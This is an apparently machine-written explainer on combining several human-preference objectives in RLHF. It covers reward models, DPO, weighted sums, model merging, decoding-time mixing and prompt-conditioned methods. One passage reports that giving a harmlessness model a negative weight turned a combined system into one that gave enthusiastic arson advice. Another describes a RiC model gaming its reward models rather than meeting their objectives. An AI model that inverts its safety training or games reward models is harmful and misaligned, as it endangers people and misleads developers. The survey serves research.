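# Combining Several Types of Human Preference in AI Training, and Testing the Result with Little Data

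## What are types of human preference, and how do models learn from them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method famous in late 2022. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning, which teaches the format of question and answer; training on human preferences, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down; and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Preferences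 matter most where no program can check the answer, and people often disagree in those cases. Researchers sort these disagreements into preference types, a term with two meanings.

### One prompt, two answers

In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. One prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The first answer says that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to correct an animal, and the second lists some ways of doing it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair as an example of answers on which annotators disagreed.

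People may split because they have different qualities in mind. Someone who asks which answer does more of what the user wanted will pick the list, while someone who asks which is less likely to lead to harm will pick the refusal. A quality people use to judge answers is called an *objective*, and the usual ones are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Someone who values all three can still choose differently depending on which they put first. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, faced this problem while building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that became the template for later RLHF. They prioritised helpfulness in the training data, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

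People who have the same question in mind can also disagree about the same two answers. An owner who considers a light smack ordinary dog training may find the refusal preachy, while one who considers it cruel may find the list repellent. If their preferences differ in the same way on many other prompts, they belong to different *user types*, groups of people who tend to prefer the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. The paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries found wide differences in values within every country, so nationality alone would be a poor way to assign people to types.

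The two senses overlap, since people who usually weigh harmlessness above helpfulness are also a type of user. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked about 1,000 people to rank answers to contested prompts and write down what a good answer should do. In one prompt, an imaginary manager wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women. The criteria for a good answer included a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental tone. These could be classed as two objectives or as the preferences of two kinds of people.

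In practice, these senses of "type" differ in who knows the label. Developers know the objective because they choose it when they write the instructions. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how workers compared answers for an earlier Anthropic assistant, judging helpfulness in one batch and harmlessness in another, so every comparison was labeled with its objective. A user type, however, is a fact about the person, and often nobody has recorded it.

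Zhang, Wang and colleagues found such disagreement in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and in 24% of the pairs in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the cases involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and far fewer came from annotators' mistakes.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate good answers that people wrote. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a person says which is better. Each judgement is called a *comparison*. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, and the person prefers a polite explanation to the advice to "just say you were busy". Developers collect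 comparisons mainly because judging answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

A comparison can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. A religious user who has to choose among four secular answers has no way to show what they wanted.

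The comparisons then train a *reward model*. This is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

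If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101 and 100 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0.

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry formula in 1929 to estimate playing strengths in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The formula also follows from a simple model of how people choose. Each answer has a true score, which a person perceives with some random error, and the person picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this model gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that everyone shares the same true scores, so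 a minority vote counts as an error of perception. This assumption is a problem when people really do want different things.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen option scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

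In the last stage the language model, now called the *policy*, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy that wanders far from them can find text that scores well and that nobody would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

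r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, making an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 0.23 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the usual name, KL penalty. It was already present in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text. The full procedure proved powerful. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

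Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but with β × log(π/π₀) as the reward of an answer. Training raises the probability of the answers people preferred relative to the ones they rejected.

### Scoring a reward model

Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so a raw score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging reward models on comparisons held out of training, on whether their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and on the behaviour they produce downstream. The most common of these measures is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score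 to the answer the person preferred; guessing gives 50%.

The top of the accuracy scale is harder to determine than the bottom. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the people left out and 72.4% on the people whose judgements were used in training. These results are better than they look, because the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. No model that produces a single ranking of answers can match all the judgements of people who contradict each other.

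Accuracy also depends on whose choice counts as correct. Hitzig and colleagues scored answers against criteria their participants had written. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the same scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's averaged ranking. The crowd's ranking is easier to predict because averaging removes much of the disagreement among individuals.

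### A 60/40 split in a pooled model

A *pooled model* is trained on everyone's comparisons together, without regard to who made them. Most reward models are pooled. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey of RLHF that the standard formula assumes all annotators share one underlying preference.

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about disciplining a pet, and without hesitation 60 choose the refusal and 40 choose the list. The pooled model is trained on these 100 comparisons without names. Its best prediction is a probability of 0.6 for the refusal, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap represents a mild preference for the refusal. The model would learn the same gap from 100 nearly indifferent people who each picked the refusal six times out of ten, because the data would look the same, even though nobody in the divided population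 has a mild preference.

The same arithmetic applies when the split comes from objectives, so 60 comparisons made for harmlessness and 40 made for helpfulness, shuffled into one file, also give a gap of 0.41. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat both cases as "hidden context", meaning information that affected the judgement but never reaches the reward model. Collecting more data of the same kind will not recover this information. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that anonymous pairwise choices cannot reveal the hidden types behind them, and that recovering the types requires rankings of three or more answers.

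Pairwise accuracy doesn't show the problem. On this prompt the pooled model scores 60%, the highest score possible for any model that gives everyone the same ranking, because it correctly predicts the preferences of all 60 people in the majority and none of the 40 in the minority.

Policy training can then amplify the mild gap. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy would write the refusal 60% of the time with β at 1, in line with the vote, and about 98% of the time with β at 0.1. With no penalty, it would never write the list. DPO has the same optimum, so removing the separate reward model does not help the minority.

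Real reward models often predict stronger preferences than this calculation implies. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority choice before training, so a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that even models trained on every individual vote still predicted similar score gaps for divisive pairs and pairs where annotators agreed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model of 2024, gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning where annotators agreed, and still 76% where most of them had called the pair a tie.

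A vote count also leaves out how much each side cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, but some poorer students never learn how they could pay for college. Whether the majority should prevail depends on the rule for combining conflicting preferences, and the pooled model applies such a rule without anyone having chosen it. A *personalised reward model*, whose scores depend on whose preferences it is predicting, could instead rank answers with and without the grant differently for the two groups. To learn to do this, it needs some information about each person, which datasets such as PRISM preserve by recording who made each judgement.

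### What a test can be short of

A test of whether a system serves several types of preference must include enough of those types. Good results on helpfulness and harmlessness are at best indirect evidence about honesty, and they don't show how the system treats religious and secular users. The test must also report results for each type separately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a case where two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model's overall prediction of 50% matches the population exactly, even though its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

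Dividing people into smaller groups exposes such errors but leaves fewer judgements for each result, and very few when the results are for individuals. Participants in both the five-country survey and the OpenAI project saw at most 20 prompts each. If a model's accuracy for one person is estimated from 20 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 70% could easily be measured as 60% or 80%.

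Many tests avoid the cost of asking people by using a reward model to predict what they would have preferred, so the model's errors affect the result. At the 70% accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured on unfamiliar labellers, three in ten predictions are wrong. If those errors fall mainly on one user type, the system that serves that type worse can score higher.

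## How are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness combined?

Developers who know which objective each comparison concerns can do better than with a pooled model by training one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the harmlessness comparisons. Every answer then gets two scores. Because the policy must still write a single answer, developers need a rule for how much helpfulness to give up for how much harmlessness. They can apply that rule to the rewards during training, to the finished models, or to each word as the system writes it.

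### Adding up the rewards

The most direct rule is a weighted sum. Each objective gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and training maximises the average of

w₁ × r₁(answer) + w₂ × r₂(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) is ordinary RLHF with a weighted sum of rewards in place of the single reward. The balance between objectives becomes part of the trained model, so each new weighting needs another full training run. Offering users eleven settings between pure helpfulness and pure harmlessness means training and storing eleven models.

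DPO has a counterpart called MODPO, which Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) use in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* MODPO sets DPO's reward, β × log(π/π₀), equal to the weighted sum w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂ and solves for the first reward:

r₁ = (β × log(π/π₀) − (1 − w) × r₂) / w

Training then adjusts the policy until this r₁ predicts people's helpfulness comparisons, while a reward model for the second objective supplies r₂. MODPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it still needs a separate training run for each weight.

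The weights mean little unless the rewards have comparable scales. Suppose answer X scores 6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and answer Y scores 7 and 0.4. With equal weights, Y has the higher total, 7.4 to 6.9. But if the typical spread of scores between answers is 2 points for helpfulness and only 0.25 for harmlessness, dividing each score by its spread puts X ahead, with 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 to Y's 3.5 + 1.6 = 5.1. The division has the same effect as giving harmlessness eight times the weight of helpfulness in the raw sum.

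Scores from different reward models have no natural common unit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that 90% of people prefer leads by about 2.2 points, and one that 60% prefer leads by about 0.4. Adding the raw scores therefore gives more influence to whichever objective people judge more consistently, which may not be the one they care about more. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales every reward to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training data. This is sensible, but it makes the meaning of the weights depend on the dataset. If nearly all the answers in the data are harmless, harmlessness scores vary little, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns slight differences into large ones.

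Training on a fixed sum of objectives can also stall. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), Tan, Li and colleagues describe how the change that would raise one objective can cancel out the change that would protect another, so the model stops improving even though a better compromise is nearby. Their remedy, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), temporarily gives less weight to one objective's losses when the others gain enough from the same change.

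### Answers that no weighting selects

One answer *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The answers that no other answer dominates form the *Pareto front*. The same idea applies to whole policies. Researchers usually compare methods by plotting each policy's average scores and seeing which method's front lies further out.

Maximizing a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose three answers to a prompt have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no weighting ranks the third answer first.

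The standard reply is that a policy can do better than the third answer by randomising. A policy that writes the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, while the third answer scores 0.4 on both. If policies may randomise, the third answer is no longer on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum loses nothing by never selecting it.

That reply is right if only averages matter. It is less convincing from the point of view of the people who get the answers, because half of them get a fully helpful but harmful answer and the other half get a useless refusal. A developer who wants every answer to score at least 0.3 on both objectives has to choose the third, balanced answer. The KL penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the starting model wrote the three answers equally often, then with equal weights and β at 0.1, the trained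 policy would write the balanced answer about 16% of the time and each extreme answer about 42% of the time.

### A floor under the secondary objectives

Weights are also hard to interpret. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even imply. Their method, MOPO, picks one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others:

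maximise the average of P(answer wins on the primary objective) − τ × (KL penalty)

subject to: average of P(answer wins on objective k) ≥ bₖ, for every secondary objective k

An answer "wins" if people would prefer it to one from the model that produced the training data. The parameter τ plays the role of β. A developer could ask for the most helpful policy that still wins at least 45% of harmlessness comparisons.

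At any moment, MOPO is still maximising a weighted sum of the objectives, but it finds the weights during training. Each secondary objective has a multiplier that rises while the policy is below that objective's floor and falls when the policy is comfortably above it. The algorithm applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate of the win rate, because an estimate from limited data may be too high. It also periodically resets each floor to a fixed fraction of the level the policy has already reached, since nobody knows in advance which floors are achievable. The developer therefore chooses that fraction, which is less transparent than promising a specific win rate.

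Agnihotri and colleagues first tried the idea on an artificial problem where they could calculate the true front. They trained one version of DPO on comparisons for one objective, another on pairs where both objectives agreed, and a third on labels from a weighted sum. All three missed large parts of the front, while maximising one reward with a floor under the other came close to it. But MOPO's floor applies to an average. In the example with three answers, leaving the KL penalty aside, a floor of 0.4 on average harmlessness would produce a policy that writes the fully helpful answer 60% of the time, the fully harmless one 40% of the time, and still never the balanced one.

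The tests of MOPO on real data used two and three objectives. Each run trained for 10,000 steps and updated only a small set of added parameters, and changing the floor requires a new run. With three objectives, ordinary RLHF on helpfulness alone had normalised rewards of 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness, while MOPO had 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. MOPO beat most of the alternatives on all three objectives, though PARM did better on harmlessness, with 0.23.

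### Merging trained models

The cost of a run for every balance led researchers to train one model per objective and combine the models afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the models' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a network computes:

θ = λ₁ × θ₁ + λ₂ × θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the models trained for the first and second objectives, and λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1. Two objectives need two training runs. After that, changing the balance between them only requires recomputing the weighted average, and the merged model is no slower to run than an ordinary one.

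Averaging the two models works because both start from the same pretrained model and fine-tuning does not move their weights far apart. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues tested merging with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised texts, using one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and weighted-sum training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. They also merged four assistant models at once, but this was a weaker test because all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they had been built.

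Later results were less favourable to merging. Yang and colleagues found that weighted-sum training consistently beat it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, proved that the best policy for a given balance of objectives need not lie on the line between the separately trained models. They also showed that merging two models that behave identically can produce a broken one. Reversing the signs of two particular matrices in an attention layer leaves a network's output unchanged, because the calculation uses only their product, but averaging the original network equally with the reversed copy sets both matrices to zero.

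Merging works better between models trained at similar weights. Tsoi and Dönmez trained MODPO models at six weights between pure harmlessness and pure helpfulness. They then tried to reproduce models trained directly at five intermediate weights, either by merging the two nearest models or by using the nearest one unchanged. The merged models' scores differed from those of the directly trained models by an average of 1.11 points for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 for the nearest models. Neither method was reliable at every weight, and merging had a large error in helpfulness when the target was 90% helpfulness.

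Personalized Soups, a method that Joel Jang and colleagues published in 2023, applies merging to users' stated preferences, such as concise or detailed answers and elementary or expert explanations. It needs one model per option rather than one per combination, so six models cover the eight combinations of three either-or choices, and 20 models cover the 1,024 combinations of ten. The comparisons they collected, the P-SOUPS dataset, later became a benchmark.

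### Mixing next-word probabilities

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, also trains one model per objective but leaves the parameters alone. All the models run side by side. At each step the system picks the next word that maximises

π₁(word)^w₁ × π₂(word)^w₂

where each π is one model's probability, taken over the text so far plus that word. Suppose a user asks something risky, and the answer could begin with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the harmlessness model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights "Sure" wins, by 0.42 to 0.28. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, "Sorry" wins by 0.43 to 0.31.

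MOD has a better theoretical justification than merging. The best policy for a reward r is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). If each model is the best policy for its own reward, raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives a policy proportional to π₀ × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β), which is exactly the policy that weighted-sum training aims for. This holds for complete answers and perfectly trained models, but MOD applies the rule one word at a time to imperfect models, so in practice it is an approximation.

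When Shi and colleagues weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally, MOD achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than merging did. MOD did worse than weighted-sum training when the objectives were only harmlessness and humour. The models MOD combines can differ in size as long as they divide text into the same units, but they must all fit in memory together and run for every word.

The weights can also be negative. A model trained to avoid harm contains the information needed to produce harmful responses, so anyone who can set the weights freely can use it for that purpose. When Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a harmlessness model a weight of −4, the combination answered a question about burning down a family home with enthusiastic advice.

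### Stating the weights in the prompt

A single model can cover many balances if it reads the desired balance in its prompt. In Rewards-in-Context (RiC), Yang and colleagues first score every answer in a dataset with each reward model. They write the scores into the prompt, to one decimal place, and train the model to reproduce the answer, maximising

log π(answer | prompt, r₁, r₂)

Training uses no reinforcement learning. Poor answers are useful too, because the model learns from them what a low-scoring answer looks like. To use the model, someone puts high scores in the prompt, and the model writes an answer to match.

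Users think in terms of priorities, so RiC converts the weight they give each objective into a target score. With two objectives, any weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the highest score seen in training. Below 0.5, the target falls in proportion to the weight, so a weight of 0.2 puts it 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. An optional second stage generates new answers with ambitious targets, discards those that score poorly on every objective, and trains on the rest.

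In tests with two and three objectives, Yang and colleagues found that RiC beat both merging and weighted-sum training. Other comparisons are mixed. Tan and colleagues gave helpfulness and harmlessness balanced weights and had a language model grade answers from 8-billion-parameter models. RiC averaged 6.49, merging 6.18 and their own method, PLC, 7.49. But when Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training, RiC's results fell sharply. It had apparently learned to score well on particular reward models more than to meet the objectives those models were meant to measure.

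DPO can use the prompt in the same way. In MO-ODPO, a method by Gupta and colleagues, the prompt contains the weights. The model writes pairs of answers, and DPO trains it on them. This needs only one model, but someone must choose which weights to use in training. According to Lee and colleagues, MO-ODPO draws them at random from a fixed distribution, which its developers tune for each task.

How often each weighting appears in training can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues trained a model with prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and varied how often each balance appeared. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it made the Pareto front (the set of best available trade-offs) collapse, and training mostly on extreme weights restored it.

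Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the mix during training. It looks for

max over π, min over α, of the average of w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂

where the weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a spread over sets of numbers that add up to 1, and α controls its shape. An adversary repeatedly shifts the spread towards the balances that the current policy serves worst, and the policy then trains on that spread. The scaling problem returns here, because an objective with larger numbers would dominate the adversary's choices. The adversary therefore works from roughly how each answer ranks within its batch on each objective, instead of from the raw rewards.

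The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, two datasets of assistant conversations and one of summaries. Lee and colleagues tested 11 balances for pairs of objectives and 13 for three objectives, the most they combined. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume, a measure of how much of the score space a front covers, on all three pairs for which they report it. On humour and helpfulness, its front was about level with that of an improved merging method. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer and ducks with all the weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences with equal weights, and refused with all the weight on harmlessness. Unlike RiC, MAESTRO kept its lead when scored with the unfamiliar reward models.

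### A gate that sets the weights for each prompt

The right balance may depend on the question. Harmlessness matters a lot when someone asks about explosives and hardly at all when they ask for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model, ArmoRM, that sets the weights from the prompt. It rates each answer on 19 objectives, and a small network called a gate reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that add up to 1. The final score is

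R = g₁(prompt) × r′₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × r′₁₉

The marks on the rewards show that they have been corrected for length. Most of the 19 ratings rose with an answer's wordiness, so combining them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the wordiness rating from each rating, choosing the multiple that brought the corrected rating's correlation with wordiness to zero.

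Training ArmoRM took very little compute because the underlying 8-billion-parameter model stayed unchanged. Fitting the 19 ratings required only an ordinary processor, and training the gate on comparisons took 10,000 steps on a single graphics card. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer. A standard Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, and a 2024 model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3.

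The 19 objectives make this look like the broadest method, but the benchmark checks only the final choice between two answers, not each rating. The gate also learns from pooled comparisons, so two people who send the same prompt get the same weights however much they disagree. (MOSLIM, a related design, has the reward model classify preferences instead of scoring answers.)

### Doing without training

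All these methods need reward models or training for each objective, which is impractical when users can ask for anything. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, use an existing model and put the objectives into words, such as "use concise language". The system then estimates how well each possible next word fits objective k:

Rₖ = β × log(π(word | prompt, objective k) / π(word | prompt))

A word scores high on an objective if mentioning that objective makes the word more likely. As the system writes, it adds up the scores for each objective k to get a total, Rₖ. It then shifts weight to objectives with lower totals by multiplying each starting weight by exp(−Rₖ/τ) and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. For example, if two objectives start with equal weights and have totals of 2 and 1, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73 when τ is 1. The system uses these weights to mix the next-word probabilities,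 much as MOD does, and refines the result before choosing a word.

The main test had 945 requests, each with four objectives from a list of 107, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 on each objective. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 43% of ordinary answers scored at least 3 on all four objectives. Listing the objectives in the prompt raised this to 70%, and MATO reached 75%, so most of the gain came from listing them. With the similarly sized Llama 3.1, the figures were 34%, 66% and 73%. When Luo and colleagues varied the number of objectives from two to ten, results generally got worse as the number rose, though MATO stayed ahead of the other training-free methods.

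Luo and colleagues compared MATO with trained methods on only one pair of objectives, helpfulness and humour, at six weightings. Weighted-sum training, RiC and MOD responded smoothly to changes in the weights but generally scored lower than the training-free methods. This is surprising, because the trained methods had used the same reward models that did the scoring. Luo and colleagues suggest the scores were lower because the test prompts differed from the training data. Listing the weights in an ordinary prompt gave high scores but poor control over the balance, while MATO did well on both.

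Three of the studies timed training. Dashes mark methods that a study did not time.

| Method | Training runs | Yang and colleagues, GPU hours | Lee and colleagues, GPU hours | Luo and colleagues, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One per balance | 1,477 | 102 | 144 |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | 623 | 18.5 | – |
| MOD | One per objective | – | – | 131 |
| RiC | One model, one or more stages | 54–153 | 20.1 | 3.4 |
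| MAESTRO | One | – | 8.95 | – |
| MATO | None | – | – | 0 |

The columns are not comparable because the studies used different models, data and numbers of balances. Yang and colleagues trained weighted sums at five balances, and Lee and colleagues at eleven. RiC needed far less computing than merging in the first study and slightly more in the second. In every column, the method that needed the least computing is the one the researchers themselves proposed. Avoiding training also makes answers slower to generate. Luo and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for RiC and for models trained on a weighted sum, 0.12 for MOD and 0.16 for MATO. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 25 seconds with RiC and 80 with MATO.

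### Which objectives conflict?

Some objectives may not need balancing, and Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether developers can identify them before training. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, and for one of these, verbosity, they trained separately towards longer and shorter answers. Before training, they measured how often the two objectives favour different answers in the data (the conflict rate) and whether the starting model's more helpful answers also score higher on the other objective (the correlation). They then trained MODPO models at a range of weights, used ArmoRM to score answers to 400 prompts, and checked whether both objectives had improved.

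| Paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | At every weight |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | At every weight |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | At two of five weights |
| Verbosity, longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | At one weight |
| Verbosity, shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | Never |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | Never |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | Never |
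| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | Never |

The measurements predicted the outcome well in the first five rows, which use HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Training for correctness raised helpfulness from 0.62 to 0.70, even with a tenth of the weight on helpfulness. A single model can therefore serve people who want both correctness and helpfulness, and there is no point in asking them to choose a balance. Making answers shorter did reduce helpfulness, so people who disagree about length need different settings.

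The last three rows use UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Training made the second objective worse every time, even though high correlations had suggested that the objectives would improve together. The trained models had started to ramble, with answers of up to about 970 words, and in some cases more than 95% of the answers repeated a four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez restricted repetition as the same models wrote, UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives, while HelpSteer scores hardly changed. Much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and honesty therefore came from how the models wrote and how ArmoRM scored their answers. The study covered two objectives at a time, with one training run per setting, and it does not show whether the answers got better or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores. Finding out would take a different evaluator,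 preferably a human one.

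## What happens when people who disagree are pooled, and what are the alternatives?

Anyone who balances helpfulness against harmlessness must still decide whose preferred balance to use. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and two user types value them as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 40% of users | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The majority mildly prefers A and likes C almost as much. The minority cares far more about the outcome. It wants B, and would much rather have C than A. If one policy has to give everyone the same answer, three reasonable rules for choosing that answer give three different results.

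### Pooled choices favour A

A pooled model learns only from which answers people chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to the others in the data. Assume, as their proof does, that people always pick the answer they value more. A then beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, and C beats B in 60%. The Borda counts are:

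- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4
- C: (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule. With three candidates, the rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. It produces the same order here, with A averaging 2.2 points per voter, C 2.0 and B 1.8.

Pooled training follows this count because it settles when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins on average. Until then, it raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the model predicts and lowers the score if it wins less often. In the example, training settles at scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The model then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time and B 63% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they average to the correct 60%.

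The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), if the second assumption fails because the reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers. The paper also notes that reducing votes to the majority choice before training produces a different rule, the Copeland rule. A still wins under this rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes each answer wins.

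The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the minority pretended to like C best, C would beat B in every comparison and its count would rise to (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, ahead of A. The minority would then get an answer worth 2 to them instead of one worth 0. Changing the voting rule would not entirely solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that if a rule always picks a single winner, and any of three or more options can win, people can manipulate it in this way in some situations unless one person decides alone.

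### The average favours B, and the worse-off group favours C

The *average-reward* rule multiplies each value by the share of people who hold it:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- C: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.22

B wins easily, although most people like it least. The *max-min* rule instead compares how the worse-off type fares under each answer:

- A: the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0
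- B: the smaller of 0 and 5 is 0
- C: the smaller of 0.7 and 2 is 0.7

C wins, although it is nobody's favourite.

Both rules treat one person's 5 as comparable with another person's 1, which simple choices between answers cannot justify. The minority would make the same choices if their true values were 0, 1 and 0.4, but the averages would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.58 for C, so A would win. The average therefore needs units in which a gain of one point matters equally for everyone.

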